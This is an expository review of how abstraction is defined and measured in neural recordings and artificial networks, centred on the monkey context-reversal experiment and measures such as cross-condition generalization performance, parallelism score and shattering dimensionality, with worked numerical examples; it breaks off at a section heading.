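# Abstraction in artificial neural networks and in brain activity: whether it is there, and how hard it is to interpret

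## What does abstraction mean for a brain or a neural network?

Abstraction means forming general knowledge from particular cases by keeping what the cases share and dropping what sets them apart. Psychologists have long studied it in people, who learn what a dog is from a limited number of dogs. More recently, neuroscientists and computer scientists have looked for it in the recorded activity of neurons and inside artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples. Several groups report that brains and trained networks learn to represent general variables, such as which of two rules is in force, although nobody told the animal or the program that such a variable exists.

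In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020), Bernardi, Benna and colleagues trained monkeys to respond to each of four pictures by either releasing a button or continuing to hold it. Correct responses to two of the pictures earned a drink. After 50 to 70 trials, the pairing of picture, response and reward changed for all four pictures at once, without any signal. The monkeys usually got the first picture after a switch wrong, but they scored above chance on the first showing of the remaining pictures, before they could have learned the new answers one by one. They had apparently worked out that the task had two sets of rules. Bernardi and colleagues call the set in force the context. It is a hidden variable, because it determines the correct responses and rewards but no single picture reveals it. We need some vocabulary to ask whether the monkey's brain represents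 this variable, and in what form.

### Neurons, units and layers

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses to other cells, and the number of pulses it sends per second is its firing rate. An artificial network imitates this loosely. Each of its units takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the total through a simple function f:

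y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice of f replaces every negative total with zero. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, the last gives the answer, and those in between are called hidden layers. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) used a small network with 28 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units each, and four outputs, one for each button a human participant could press. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, which gives about 20,000 weights.

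Training, rather than a programmer, sets these weights. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) characterizes a network by three things: its architecture, an objective function that scores how well it performs the task, and a learning rule that changes the weights to improve the score. Training usually starts from random weights. The program compares the network's answer with the desired one, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. The designer chooses the inputs, the objective and the rule, and what happens in the hidden layers results from training.

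Neuroscientists use "representation" to mean a systematic relation between features of the world and the activity of neurons. A standard example is the place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus (a deep brain structure important for memory) that fires most when the animal is in a particular location. Philosophers disagree about whether such a relation counts as representation. For recordings, it is enough to define a representation as the pattern of activity that accompanies a given input, situation or variable.

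Even modest claims can be wrong. Poldrack gives the example of a long dispute about a region on the underside of the brain. Researchers named it the fusiform face area in 1997 because it responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. Others then found that it also responded when car experts looked at cars and bird-watchers looked at birds. Nearly everyone is an expert on faces, so it is hard to tell whether the region is responding to faces or to things people know well. The same problem arises when researchers find "the rule" in neural activity, because some other feature of the task may have changed along with the rule.

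### Activity as a point in a space

Recording one neuron at a time gives a poor picture of this, so researchers record many together. Suppose three neurons fire at 5, 20 and 12 pulses per second. The list (5, 20, 12) is the population activity at that moment, and it marks a point in a space with three axes, one per neuron. A hundred neurons need a hundred axes, but distances and angles still work as they do in three dimensions. The activity of an artificial network's units can be described in the same way. Bernardi and colleagues plot one point for each experimental condition, meaning each combination of picture, response and reward, and study how the points lie relative to one another.

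To test whether the activity carries information about a variable, researchers fit a linear decoder, called a linear probe in machine learning, on trials whose labels are known and see whether it predicts the labels of other trials. The decoder multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the products and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Geometrically, this puts a flat boundary through the space, with one value of the variable on each side.

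A variable can be decoded without being in an abstract format. The format is abstract when the activity codes the variable in the same way whatever the values of the other variables, so that a decoder fitted in some conditions also works in the rest. Bernardi and colleagues consider a population in which every condition has its own arbitrary pattern. With enough neurons and little noise, a linear decoder will separate the two contexts perfectly, but it will separate any other grouping of the conditions just as well, including meaningless ones. The patterns do not reflect what the conditions of one context have in common.

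### Process, product and abstract concepts

Psychologists used the word "abstraction" first, and they give it several meanings. In *Abstraction and concepts*, Yee (2019) distinguishes three of them. The article introduces a special issue of *Language, Cognition and Neuroscience* on human concepts. It discusses eight contributions by other researchers and by Yee with a co-author, and reports no experiment of its own. It is useful for studying neurons and networks as a source of definitions, but it offers no evidence that either of them abstracts.

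For Yee, abstraction is the process by which people aggregate across individual episodes of experience. If a leaf once stuck to your dog's coat, it contributes little to what you know about dogs, because it did not recur. What recurs becomes more prominent. Yee calls the result "abstracted" knowledge, and it comes in degrees. The concept of a goldendoodle (a cross between a golden retriever and a poodle) keeps a good deal of detail, the concept of a dog leaves out coat length, and the concept of an animal leaves out size and shape too. "Abstract" concepts, such as truth, have no obvious basis in the senses or in movement. Yee puts them at the far end of the same scale and holds that people can acquire them only by relying heavily on language or by aggregating across very diverse episodes. Laboratory monkeys don't have language, so only the second route is open to them.

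A single scale probably doesn't cover all of this. In *A Context-Sensitive and Non-Linguistic Approach to Abstract Concepts*, Langland-Hassan and Davis (2022) point out that a concept may count as abstract because the things it covers are very diverse, or because nobody can perceive them, and that a concept can meet one criterion without the other. Organisms, for example, are extremely diverse, yet anyone who sees a dog sees an organism. The number seven is invisible, but there is only one of it, so there is no diversity to abstract away from. They also cite an analysis in which people's ratings of how concrete a word is correlated only weakly, at 0.26 to 0.35, with how specific the word is. They recommend concentrating on diversity, which also suits experiments on neurons, because the researcher can vary the conditions and see what stays constant. The monkeys' context is partly abstract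 in both senses, because its instances differ in picture, response and reward, and no picture shows it. But it is much more limited than truth, since it is a variable with two values that an experimenter fixed in advance.

Hampton (2003), in *Abstraction and context in concept representation*, explains what abstraction has to store using the example of a pigeon that gets food for pecking a red key and none for pecking a yellow one. Later it also pecks at shades it has never seen, and pecks more at those closer to red. To do this, it must store which dimension matters (colour, not size or shape), which values on that dimension predict food, and how widely those values range. It must also discard other details, or at least keep them separate. The discarded details may matter when the task changes.

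The words "or at least keep it separate" are needed because an abstract format does not require the brain to throw anything away. The activity can code the context along one direction and the reward along another, so a decoder for either can ignore the other. The format does keep Hampton's idea of context independence. Newton's first law of motion applies almost anywhere, while a memory of the last scene of *Casablanca* makes sense only within that film. On this view, a neural code for a rule is abstract if it stays the same when the picture on the screen changes.

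"Generalization" also has several meanings. Yee uses it for applying what one has learned to new situations, which presupposes that abstraction has already happened. Other authors use it for deriving general knowledge from instances, which Yee calls abstraction. Studies of neural activity also apply the word to the researcher's decoder. A decoder fitted to an animal's neurons may fail in a new situation that the animal handles well, or succeed in one that the animal handles badly.

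### Does anything general have to be stored?

Jones, a contributor to the special issue, disputes the implication that the learner stores something general in memory. According to Yee, Jones argues that research on categorization shows that people retain information about individual episodes, so models that store all the episodes may fit human performance better than models that summarize them. In these exemplar models, the general pattern appears only at retrieval, when a question makes the system combine the stored cases. Semantic memory (general knowledge about the world) would then not need a separate store from episodic memory (the record of particular events).

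*When does abstraction occur in semantic memory* (Jones, 2018) bases its argument on a classic 1968 experiment by Posner and Keele. They made several random dot patterns, called prototypes, and distorted each one to produce the patterns that participants would study. Participants learned to sort these distortions into categories without ever seeing the prototypes. When tested immediately, they did best on the patterns they had studied, but they did better on the unseen prototypes than on new distortions. After a delay, they did better on the prototypes than on the studied patterns. The natural interpretation is that people had formed the prototype and stored it in a more durable kind of memory.

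In the 1980s Hintzman showed that this reading is not the only possible one. His computer model, MINERVA 2, stores every case and nothing else. Given a test item, the model compares it with all the stored cases at once and returns their sum, with each case weighted by its similarity to the item. This was enough to reproduce the main results.

As a toy example, suppose each case has four features, each present (1) or absent (0), and the stored cases are 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111. The prototype, 1111, is not among them. We score a test item by counting the features on which it agrees with each stored case, raising each count to some power so that close matches weigh more, and adding the results.

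| Test item | Agreement with the four stored cases | Score with 5th power | Score with 3rd power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110, stored | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 1,120 | 88 |
| 1111, the prototype, never stored | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 972 | 108 |
| 1100, new | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 488 | 56 |

With the higher power, the studied item ranks first, then the prototype, then the new item, which is the order people show when tested immediately. The lower power is a crude stand-in for blurred memories, in which an exact match stands out less. With it, the prototype ranks first, although the memory does not contain 1111 in either case.

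Jones extends the argument to the meanings of words. Most computer models of word meaning, including word2vec, a simple neural network from 2013, compress all the contexts in which a word occurs into one list of a few hundred numbers. Jones classes them as prototype models and says one weakness is that they average the financial and riverside senses of "bank" together. An exemplar model by Kwantes instead keeps a record of every document in which each word occurred. It still treats two synonyms that never occur in the same document as similar, because it retrieves many of the same other words for both. It also keeps the two senses of "bank" available, since a question about rivers can activate only the records for the riverside sense.

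Jones describes research on categorization as having very much converged on exemplar models. Hampton is more reserved and cites experiments by J. David Smith in which people seem to form a prototype, mainly when a category has many members and is easy to distinguish from other categories. Hampton also notes that exemplar models involve a little abstraction, because they represent each case only by its position on a few dimensions and leave out its other details. So the two camps disagree less about whether a general pattern arises than about when it arises and how much detail is kept.

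Yee replies that semantic knowledge could exist without a separate semantic store, since semantic memory may be a process and not a structure. Yee's definition of abstraction already allows for general information that people compute at retrieval. Yee adds that none of the contributors believes abstraction discards individual instances entirely. An earlier chapter by Yee, Jones and McRae (2018), in *Semantic Memory*, also found no strict division between general knowledge and the episodes from which people acquire it. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it makes abstraction harder to look for in a recording, since there may be nothing general to find until the subject has a question to answer.

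The dispute returned in 2026 over language models, networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) followed GPT-2 small, a language model first released in 2019, through its training. They compared its predictions after 35 verbs such as "give" and "sell" with those after 36 verbs of motion such as "go" and "walk". The predictions for the two classes diverged about 50 training steps before those for verbs within a class began to differ. For two other classes of verb, both changes came at the same time. Jian and Manning also used a simple count of which words occur with which verbs as a stand-in for exemplar learning, and there the differences between individual verbs appeared first. They concluded that the network has a bias towards abstraction.

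Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, answered with simulated learners that do nothing but memorize. Each verb has its own tally of words, and no information passes from one verb to another. After n observations of a verb, the learner estimates the probability that word t goes with it as

(count of t + k) / (n + kV)

where V is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000 words, and k is a number of imaginary observations that every word gets in advance. A large k makes the learner slow to react to any single observation. With k at 0.1 or below, differences between individual verbs came first in at least 98% of the runs. With k at 1, differences between the classes came first in 70%, although nothing in the learner represents a class. The explanation lies in the two criteria, which Houghton and Kapatsinski took over from the original study. Classes count as distinct once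 distances between them consistently rank above distances within them, however tiny both may be, whereas individual verbs count as distinct only once their distances pass a fixed size. A cautious learner meets the ranking criterion first.

As Houghton and Kapatsinski acknowledge, this leaves open whether GPT-2 learns abstractions first, but the order of learning can no longer settle the question. They also question the distinction between knowing a class of verbs and knowing each verb in it. Learning which words go with "give" includes learning what "give" shares with "sell", so knowledge of the class may be part of the knowledge of each verb and may not exist separately. The monkeys' context is a somewhat clearer case. The same four pictures appear in both contexts, so even a complete memory of single pictures would not sort the trials by context, though a memory of whole sequences of trials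 might.

### What "implicitly present" can mean

Researchers and commentators sometimes say that a general variable is "implicitly present" in a brain or a network. The phrase can mean several things, some of them stronger claims than others.

The weakest claim is that nobody programmed the variable, which is true of practically everything in the hidden layers of a trained network. A stronger claim is that nobody labelled the variable either, meaning that neither the input nor the feedback during training contains a label for it. The monkeys' context meets this condition. The rules in the experiment by Ito and colleagues do not, because their network has input units that indicate which rules apply on each trial. In that case, only the way the hidden layers arrange the rules emerges from training.

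"Implicit" often describes how the activity carries the variable. Bernardi and colleagues rarely found neurons that responded to a single variable. Most showed mixed selectivity, responding to several variables at once, so a researcher looking for a "context neuron" might well have found none. A network's weights can be just as mixed. Houghton and Kapatsinski describe a 1986 network that learned the past tense of English verbs, in which the same connections carried both the regular rule and the patterns of particular verbs.

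Finally, a variable may be implicit, like the prototype in MINERVA 2, which the model computes only at retrieval. Linear decoders raise a related concern, because the researcher supplies the labels and fits the weights, and perhaps no later neuron or unit computes the same weighted sum. In that case, the researcher can read the variable but the system itself does not use it.

### What researchers measure

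Later studies of neurons and networks deal with the process of abstraction and its product, and very little with concepts like truth. They measure four different things and call each of them abstraction. Bernardi and colleagues test whether a decoder transfers to conditions left out of its training, and call the score cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP). Ilin, Watson and Kozma (2017), in *Abstraction hierarchy in deep learning neural networks*, and Kozma, Ilin and Siegelmann (2018), in *Evolution of Abstraction Across Layers in Deep Learning Neural Networks*, follow how abstraction changes from one layer of a network to the next. Ito and colleagues look for reusable parts of tasks, such as a rule of logic or a rule for moving a finger, whose patterns of activity stay similar when people or networks combine them in new ways. Goudar, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2023), in *Schema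 formation in a neural population subspace underlies learning-to-learn*, look for a schema, a structure that a network carries over from one problem to the next so that it learns each new problem faster.

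## How can abstraction be measured in neural activity?

A linear decoder can read a variable that is not in an abstract format, as the case of arbitrary patterns showed, and it needs few neurons to do so. In a plane, a straight line can split three points into any two groups, unless the points all lie on one line. In three dimensions, a flat plane can do this for four points. In general, n neurons give n dimensions, which are enough for n + 1 points in random positions. The monkeys' task has eight conditions (four pictures in each of two contexts), so seven neurons with random responses would let a decoder split them into any two groups. Bernardi and colleagues recorded far more than that, with over 300 neurons in each of three brain areas.

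Real responses also vary from trial to trial, so each condition is a cloud of points, and a decoder makes errors where the clouds overlap. Testing the decoder on trials it wasn't fitted to guards against fitting this noise. But those trials come from the same eight conditions, so the decoder can do well even if the eight patterns of activity are unrelated. Shortly after a picture appeared, Bernardi and colleagues could decode the context with about 90% accuracy from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Yet decoders fitted in some conditions performed at chance in the others.

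They therefore measure how the conditions lie relative to one another for every dichotomy, meaning every division of the conditions into two equal groups. There are 70 ways to choose four conditions out of eight, but this counts each division twice, so there are 35 dichotomies. Each is a candidate variable. Three have names in this task: context, value (whether a correct response earns a drink) and action (releasing or holding the button). The other 32 serve as a comparison, since a variable that the brain treats as special should stand out from them.

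### Four arrangements of the same conditions

In a simple example, picture A earns a reward only in context 1 and picture C only in context 2. Showing each picture in each context gives four conditions, which cover every combination of context and value. These conditions can be split into two pairs by context, by value or by picture, which gives three dichotomies. The split by picture is the "exclusive-or" of the other two variables, which means that the picture can be worked out from context and value together but not from either alone.

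Bernardi and colleagues compare four ways in which the population activity might arrange these conditions. If every condition has its own random pattern, a decoder can read all three groupings. But if a context decoder is trained only on the rewarded conditions, each unrewarded condition is equally likely to fall on either side of its boundary. If the patterns instead form one cluster per context, a decoder trained the same way also works on the unrewarded conditions. But a decoder can then read only the context, at least when nothing but noise separates the conditions within a cluster.

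A square can represent two abstract variables at once, with context along one side and value along the other. But a linear decoder cannot tell picture A from picture C, because no flat boundary separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. If the square is distorted so that its corners no longer lie in one plane, a linear decoder can read context, value and picture. The decoders for context and value still transfer if the distortion is not too large.

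| Arrangement | Context decoder transfers | Value decoder transfers | Groupings a linear decoder can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | no | context, value, picture |
| Clustered by context | yes | no | context |
| Square | yes | yes | context, value |
| Distorted square | yes | yes | context, value, picture |

The sides of the square don't have to line up with the axes. One neuron could respond only to context and another only to value, an arrangement that *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) calls "aligned". Rotating the square gives both neurons mixed selectivity but doesn't change the distances, the angles or the accuracy of a linear decoder. An abstract format therefore doesn't require specialized neurons. It doesn't require clusters either. A test for clustering alone would have found the context in only one of the three brain areas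 where Bernardi and colleagues found it in an abstract format.

### Cross-condition generalization performance

CCGP measures transfer directly. For a given dichotomy, Bernardi and colleagues train a linear decoder on trials from three of the four conditions on each side, then test it on trials from the remaining two conditions. CCGP is the average accuracy over all 16 ways to choose the training conditions, and chance accuracy is 50%.

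A score above 50% may still be luck, since random patterns sometimes line up. A "geometric random model" built from the data allows for this. It moves the cloud of each condition to a random location, rescales the locations to preserve the conditions' overall spread, and rotates each cloud by reassigning its responses among the neurons. Repeating this many times shows how much CCGP varies when the variable is decodable but nothing links the conditions that share a value. A variable counts as abstract if its CCGP lies clearly outside that range.

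The usual alternative is to shuffle the condition labels across trials, separately for each neuron, which destroys nearly all information about the conditions. This is a natural control for ordinary decoding, which tests whether there is any information at all. Bernardi and colleagues considered both controls and used whichever gave the wider error bars, which was the geometric model for CCGP and the shuffle for decoding accuracy and PS.

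CCGP can also be informative when it falls well below 50%. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) simulated neurons for a task in which a blue square or a green diamond predicts a reward, while a blue diamond or a green square predicts none. In their "minimal" model, the neurons respond strongly only to this exclusive-or of colour and shape. A colour decoder trained only on squares learns to label the "reward" pattern blue, because the blue square has that pattern. Among diamonds, the green one has it, so the decoder gets both diamonds wrong. A decoder for the exclusive-or transfers perfectly in the same model, which shows that an exclusive-or can be an abstract variable in its own right if the activity is organized around it.

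### Parallelism score

PS measures the geometry behind this transfer without fitting a decoder. A variable's coding direction is the direction in which activity moves when only that variable changes. If this direction is the same in every situation, a boundary fitted in one situation should also work in the others.

For a dichotomy of eight conditions, call the average patterns on one side a₁ to a₄ and those on the other b₁ to b₄. Each pair gives a coding direction of length 1:

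vᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) / |aᵢ − bᵢ|

The cosine of the angle between two such directions is their dot product vᵢ · vⱼ. Four directions form six pairs, and the score for this way of matching the conditions is the average of the six cosines. Bernardi and colleagues try all 24 ways of matching the a's with the b's and keep the highest average, to avoid assuming which conditions belong together. Taking the maximum raises the score even for random data, so they put the shuffled data through the same procedure.

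With many neurons, random coding directions are nearly at right angles, so the cosines between them are close to zero. The parallelism score (PS) is quick to compute, but it uses only the mean response to each condition and ignores the shape of the noise.

### Shattering dimensionality

Besides supporting transfer, a representation can be useful because it is flexible. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* defines flexibility by how many different dichotomies a linear readout can implement. Bernardi and colleagues measure this with shattering dimensionality (SD). They fit an ordinary decoder to each of the 35 dichotomies, test it on left-out trials from the same conditions, and average the 35 accuracies. When SD is high, a downstream neuron that computes a weighted sum could, in principle, produce many different responses from the same activity.

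Bernardi and colleagues compare the recorded SD with that of a perfectly factorized representation, the eight-condition version of the square, which is a box with context, value and action along its three sides. They simulate such boxes with noise, choose the side lengths so that the simulated CCGP of each variable matches the recorded one, and compute the SD of 100 of them. The recorded SD was higher in all three brain areas, so the conditions do not form a plain box in any of them.

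SD differs from an ordinary count of dimensions. It can be high even when principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which activity varies most, describes the recordings well with a few directions. This is because a small displacement in a further direction is enough to make another grouping readable, if there is little noise along that direction.

### A worked example

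Let the context c and the value v each be +1 or −1, and let three neurons respond with the activity

(c, v, k·c·v)

where negative numbers mean activity below a neuron's average. The product c·v is the exclusive-or: it is +1 when the two variables match and −1 when they differ. The number k sets how strongly the third neuron responds to it. With k = 0 the four conditions form a flat square. With k = 1 all four points are equally far apart, and nothing marks out context or value as special.

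When v = +1, changing the context from −1 to +1 moves the activity by (2, 0, 2k). When v = −1, the same change moves it by (2, 0, −2k). The product of these two vectors is 4 − 4k², and each has a squared length of 4 + 4k². The cosine between them is therefore

PS = (1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

The other way of pairing the conditions gives a cosine of 0, so for k between 0 and 1 this is the maximum.

Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each neuron would cause some errors when a context decoder fit at v = +1, with its direction along (1, 0, k), is used at v = −1. The two contexts at v = −1 lie (1 − k²)/√(1 + k²) from the decoder's boundary, on opposite sides. For k = 0.5 this distance is 0.67, or 1.34 standard deviations, so noise pushes the activity across the boundary on about 9% of trials. A decoder for the exclusive-or can use the third neuron, where the two groups lie at +k and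 −k.

| k | PS for context | Error, context, all conditions in training | Error, context, decoder moved to the other value | Error, exclusive-or | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 2% | 50% | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2% | 9% | 16% | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 50% | 2% | 0.98 |

The third column shows why ordinary decoding is uninformative here. A decoder with access to all four conditions reads the context from the first neuron and is wrong on 2% of trials for every value of k, even though the representation goes from fully abstract to not abstract at all as k varies. SD is the average accuracy over the three groupings, with each grouping read from its own neuron.

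In the middle row, the distorted square keeps most of both kinds of flexibility. A context decoder transfers with 91% accuracy, and an exclusive-or decoder, which is useless on the flat square, reaches 84%. The third neuron accounts for only 11% of the variance between conditions.

CCGP values from experiments with different numbers of conditions are not directly comparable. With four conditions, the complete CCGP includes training pairs that differ in both context and value. A decoder trained on such a pair cannot separate the two variables and scores 0.5 on the remaining pair. As Bernardi and colleagues point out, even a perfect square with little noise therefore has a CCGP of only 0.75 for context and value, and 0 for their exclusive-or. With eight conditions at the corners of a cube and three training conditions on each side, the CCGP for a named variable rises to 1.

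### From the angle to the error

The same calculation works for more than this one example. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider a decoder that learns to tell squares from circles among red objects and then has to do so among blue ones. They derive the approximate error

error ≈ Φ(−(d / 2σ) · α)

Here α is the cosine between the coding directions for shape in red and in blue objects, d is the distance between the average patterns for blue squares and blue circles, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise among blue objects along the decoder's direction. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The averages for blue squares and circles lie d/2 on either side of their midpoint. Only the part of this distance along the decoder's direction, αd/2, affects its output, and the decoder makes an error when noise outweighs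 that part. The error is 50% when α = 0 and higher when α is negative, because the decoder then points the wrong way. The values for k = 0.5 (α = 0.6, d = 2.24, σ = 0.5) give the 9% in the table.

Yang and colleagues also show that any representation of two binary variables is a sum of four parts: a constant, one part that changes sign with each variable, and an interaction that changes sign with their product. If the parts are at right angles to one another, then

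α = (S² − I²) / (S² + I²)

where S is the length of the part for the variable in question and I is the length of the interaction. The worked example has S = 1 and I = k. What lowers the cosine in general is therefore the interaction, the part of the activity that makes the effect of one variable depend on the other.

The formula assumes that the decoder's direction is the difference between the two training averages, that the noise along it is roughly normal, and that the blue objects are re-centred on their own midpoint before the decoder classifies them. A higher cosine guarantees a lower error only if d and σ stay fixed. In a network that Yang and colleagues trained on artificial data, the measured error followed the formula closely.

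These assumptions help explain why, as Bernardi and colleagues warn, a high PS does not guarantee a high CCGP. Even when the coding directions are parallel, the test conditions may lie much closer together than the training conditions, which makes d small. Elongated noise may tilt the fitted decoder away from the line between the averages. Or the conditions may form a slanted parallelogram, so a change in value also shifts the activity along the context direction.

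The slant can make transfer fail completely. Suppose two neurons respond with (c + v, v). The coding direction for context is the same at both values, so PS is 1. At v = +1 the two contexts lie at 2 and 0 on the first axis, and a decoder trained there puts its boundary at 1. At v = −1 they lie at 0 and −2, both below the boundary, so the decoder assigns both conditions to the same context. Re-centring would fix this, but a downstream neuron with a fixed threshold has no obvious way to do it. PS and CCGP are best reported together, because PS measures only the angle between coding directions, while CCGP also depends on the other factors that affect transfer.

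The noise is hard to measure in recordings. Bernardi and colleagues recorded only small numbers of neurons at a time, so they built artificial trials by taking each neuron's response from a randomly chosen trial of the same condition. This removes correlations between neurons within a condition, and those correlations are part of the noise's shape.

### Transfer against the number of readouts

The flat square would be the best arrangement if transfer were all that mattered. However, *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) describes disentangled representations like this one as inefficient for storing memories and for binding together information about several variables.

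Binding is the problem of keeping track of which properties belong to the same object. Let c now stand for colour and v for shape, and suppose that two objects appear at once and the responses to them add. A red square with a blue circle gives (1, 1, k) + (−1, −1, k) = (0, 0, 2k), and a red circle with a blue square gives (0, 0, −2k). The two scenes differ only because of the interaction, which also harms transfer. On a flat square, where k = 0, they produce identical activity, and no decoder can tell them apart.

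*Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023) analyses this tradeoff in monkeys choosing between two gambles, one on the left of a screen and one on the right. It describes the neural responses to the four combinations of value (high or low) and position (left or right) as the corners of a rectangle, with a displacement added to each corner. How often a decoder assigns a value to the wrong position depends only on the size of the displacements. A value decoder trained on one position and tested on the other makes fewer errors as the rectangle gets longer in the value direction, and more as the displacements grow. Both kinds of error are low in a region between the extremes, but this region shrinks as the number of features, or the number of values each feature can take, grows. The low errors possible with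 four conditions may therefore not carry over to tasks with more conditions.

Noise also affects how good the compromise is. Bernardi and colleagues simulated a cube in a space of 100 neurons and moved its corners in random directions by increasing distances. With a noise level of 0.2, CCGP and SD could both be close to 1. With a noise level of 1, any gain in one lowered the other. Similarly, in the worked example with k = 0.5, the transferred context decoder and the exclusive-or decoder both err on less than 1% of trials at a noise level of 0.2, but on 25% and 31% at a noise level of 1.

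*Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) analyses a linear readout that learns several tasks depending on the same underlying variables, and separates its error on new cases into four geometric terms, one of which covers correlated noise. Disentangled representations emerge as an optimal solution, but the best code shifts from low to high dimensional as the readout gets more examples. The readout has to rely on shared structure when it has few examples, but can use the extra dimensions once it has many. A low CCGP in a well-practised animal therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a poor representation.

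### What the measures leave out

All three measures concern linear readout. A variable may be coded consistently along a curve, or as an exclusive-or on a flat square, in a way that a linear decoder cannot read but a network with one hidden layer could read easily. Restricting the decoder makes sense because a sufficiently powerful one could itself compute the variable from the raw inputs. But with this restriction, a low score rules out only linearly readable abstract codes.

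A fitted linear decoder may also perform better than any readout in the brain. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) illustrates this with two classes of points in a plane, which differ along one axis and have a varying amount of irrelevant spread along the other. The best decoder uses the same direction however large the spread is. Almost any randomly chosen direction also separates the classes when the spread is small, but few do when it is large. A downstream neuron has to find its weights from limited experience, so two representations with equal decoding scores may differ greatly in how easily the rest of the system can read them.

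The researcher must also choose the conditions in advance. This is simple with four pictures and two contexts, but many variables are continuous. Johnston and colleagues had to divide the values of the gambles into high and low. In *A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts*, the input to a simulated network was a continuous number, so computing CCGP required splitting the inputs within each context at their average, training the decoder on one half and testing it on the other. A different split could give a different score. The dichotomies also leave out any variable that the experimenter did not vary, and their number grows very quickly with the number of conditions.

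The decoder is tested on conditions left out of its training, but the monkeys had experienced all eight conditions many times. Bernardi and colleagues explicitly assume that transfer between familiar conditions is a good proxy for transfer to new ones. They suggest testing this assumption by teaching the animal a new cue for each context, pairing it with only three of the context's four conditions, and then presenting the fourth. If the geometry supports generalization, the animal should connect the cue with the fourth condition the first time they appear together.

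Finally, none of the measures shows that the system uses the variable, and Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that remembering trial sequences could be enough to do the monkeys' task. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) noted that researchers had found abstract representations in several brain areas, but that the link between these representations and behaviour remained unclear. Comparing the scores with an animal's errors or reaction times can strengthen the case for a link. Testing it directly requires changing the activity along the coding direction and checking whether behaviour changes too.

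## Do brain recordings show abstract representations?

In recordings from monkeys, people and mice, a linear decoder can read some variables even in conditions it was not trained on. But experiments differ in which brain areas carry these variables and in when the abstract format appears. The monkey experiment by Bernardi and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence, and several later studies address questions it left open.

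### The reversal task

In each trial, a monkey held down a button and watched the screen until one of the four pictures appeared for half a second. If the correct response was to release the button, the monkey had to do so within 900 milliseconds after the picture disappeared. A correct response to an unrewarded picture earned no drink but let the monkey avoid a pause and a repeat of the same trial. Switching the context reversed the correct response to all four pictures but changed the reward for only two of them. This kept response and reward independent, so the eight conditions covered every combination of context, value and action.

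Once a monkey had made its first correct inference after a switch, it stayed at about 90% correct for the rest of the block. The trials of one context are linked only by their tendency to follow one another, since no single picture, response or reward is common to all of them. The monkeys must therefore have learned something about the order of events.

The context switched without warning, but on about a tenth of the trials, a red or blue frame at the edge of the screen showed which context applied. The frame appeared with only one picture in each context and never in the first five trials after a switch, so it cannot explain the monkeys' quick recovery. Over long training, though, it could have helped them learn that there were two contexts. Bernardi and colleagues left these trials out of their analyses, which excludes neural responses to the frame itself but not the effects of anything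 the monkeys may have learned from it.

The researchers began recording only once both monkeys performed the task steadily. They recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex (a frontal region on the inner surface of the brain) and 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

### Before and after the picture

The first analysis covers 900 milliseconds of activity, ending 100 milliseconds after the picture appears, before neurons in these areas can respond to it. The monkey does not yet know which picture is coming, but it can prepare by keeping track of the context. Remembering the last trial also helps, since an unexpected outcome is the only sign that the context has changed. The eight conditions in this analysis are therefore those of the previous trial.

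A decoder could read most of the 35 dichotomies in all three areas, but very few had a cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) above the range of the geometric random model. CCGP was above that range for context and value in every area, but for action only in the two frontal areas, although a decoder could also read action in the hippocampus. Shattering dimensionality (SD), the mean decoding accuracy across all the dichotomies, was 0.70 in the hippocampus, 0.74 in the anterior cingulate and 0.75 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The activity therefore represented a few variables abstractly while still allowing a decoder to read many other dichotomies. Bernardi and colleagues found the same combination in a simulated network that they trained to sort handwritten digits.

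The second analysis starts 100 milliseconds after the picture appears and again lasts 900 milliseconds. Value and action now refer to the current trial.

| Area | Abstract before the picture | Abstract after the picture | SD before | SD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | context, value | context, value, action | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Anterior cingulate | context, value, action | value, action; context very weakly | 0.74 | 0.88 |
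| Dorsolateral prefrontal | context, value, action | value, action | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Ordinary decoding of context was about 90% accurate both in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after the picture appeared and in the anterior cingulate before it appeared. But CCGP for context was at chance in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and about 80% in the anterior cingulate. A researcher who had used only ordinary decoding would have concluded that the two populations represent the context equally well.

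Bernardi and colleagues suggest that making the decision disrupts the format. The correct response to the same picture is a release in one context and a hold in the other, so the monkey has to combine picture and context, and no weighted sum of the two gives the answer. Neurons that respond to particular combinations can solve this, but they also make the effect of context depend on the picture, and this kind of interaction prevents transfer. The rise in SD fits this explanation. However, the planned action becomes readable almost as soon as the picture does, and the interval between them was too short to analyse separately. The format then returns in both frontal areas before the next picture, so in this task at least, whether a population of neurons has an abstract representation can change within a second.

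### What happens on error trials

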